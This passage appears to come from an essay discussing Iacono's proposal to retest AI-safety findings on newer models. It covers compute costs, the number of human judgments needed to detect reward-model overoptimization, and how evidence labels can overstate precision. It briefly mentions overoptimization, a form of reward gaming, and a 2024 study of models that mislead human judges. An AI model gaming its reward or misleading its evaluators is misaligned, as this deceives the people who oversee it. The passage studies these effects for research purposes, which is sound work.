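Retests vary widely in how much computing they need, and critics could reasonably object that some need too much. Each corrected run by Fluri and colleagues took eight A100 processors about three days, or roughly 580 GPU-hours, and they gave their tight computing budget as one reason for leaving out a useful comparison. All 67 runs in Canale's planned experiment took 68 GPU-hours in total, because the method trained only small additions to existing models.

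Iacono recommends saving effort by choosing a small set of revealing cases in advance and testing only those on newer models. For overoptimization, this could mean comparing just two saved copies of a policy, one from the middle of training and one from the end. If the earlier copy beats the starting model 60% of the time and the later one 50%, about 390 judgments of each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per judgment, as in the WebGPT study, that is about 130 hours of work. Detecting a drop of only 5 points would take about four times as long, and judging agentic work would take longer still.

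Training the policy costs far more than judging it, and only a few companies can train a frontier model. But those companies already train such policies and could save the intermediate copies. The cost objection is therefore strongest for outside researchers, who can't afford the most useful test. They could still run retests on smaller models to see whether a new kind of judge changes the effect.

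The other objection is that a label makes uncertain evidence look exact. An entry of 7 billion parameters records only the largest size researchers tested, but readers could take it to mean that the finding holds up to that size and fails beyond it. The label has no confidence score or half-life because either would also look more exact than the evidence allows. Iacono also declines to estimate a general rate of decay and describes the paper's classification of claims as an unvalidated reporting aid.

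Even without numbers, choosing the retest conditions takes judgment about which changes matter, and two careful people may choose differently. Iacono lists this as an open question, along with whether small retests predict the results of full ones. A label can also include only what researchers disclosed. A label on the 2024 study of misleading models would have listed its models, tasks and human judges, but not the shortened stories, because the paper did not mention them.
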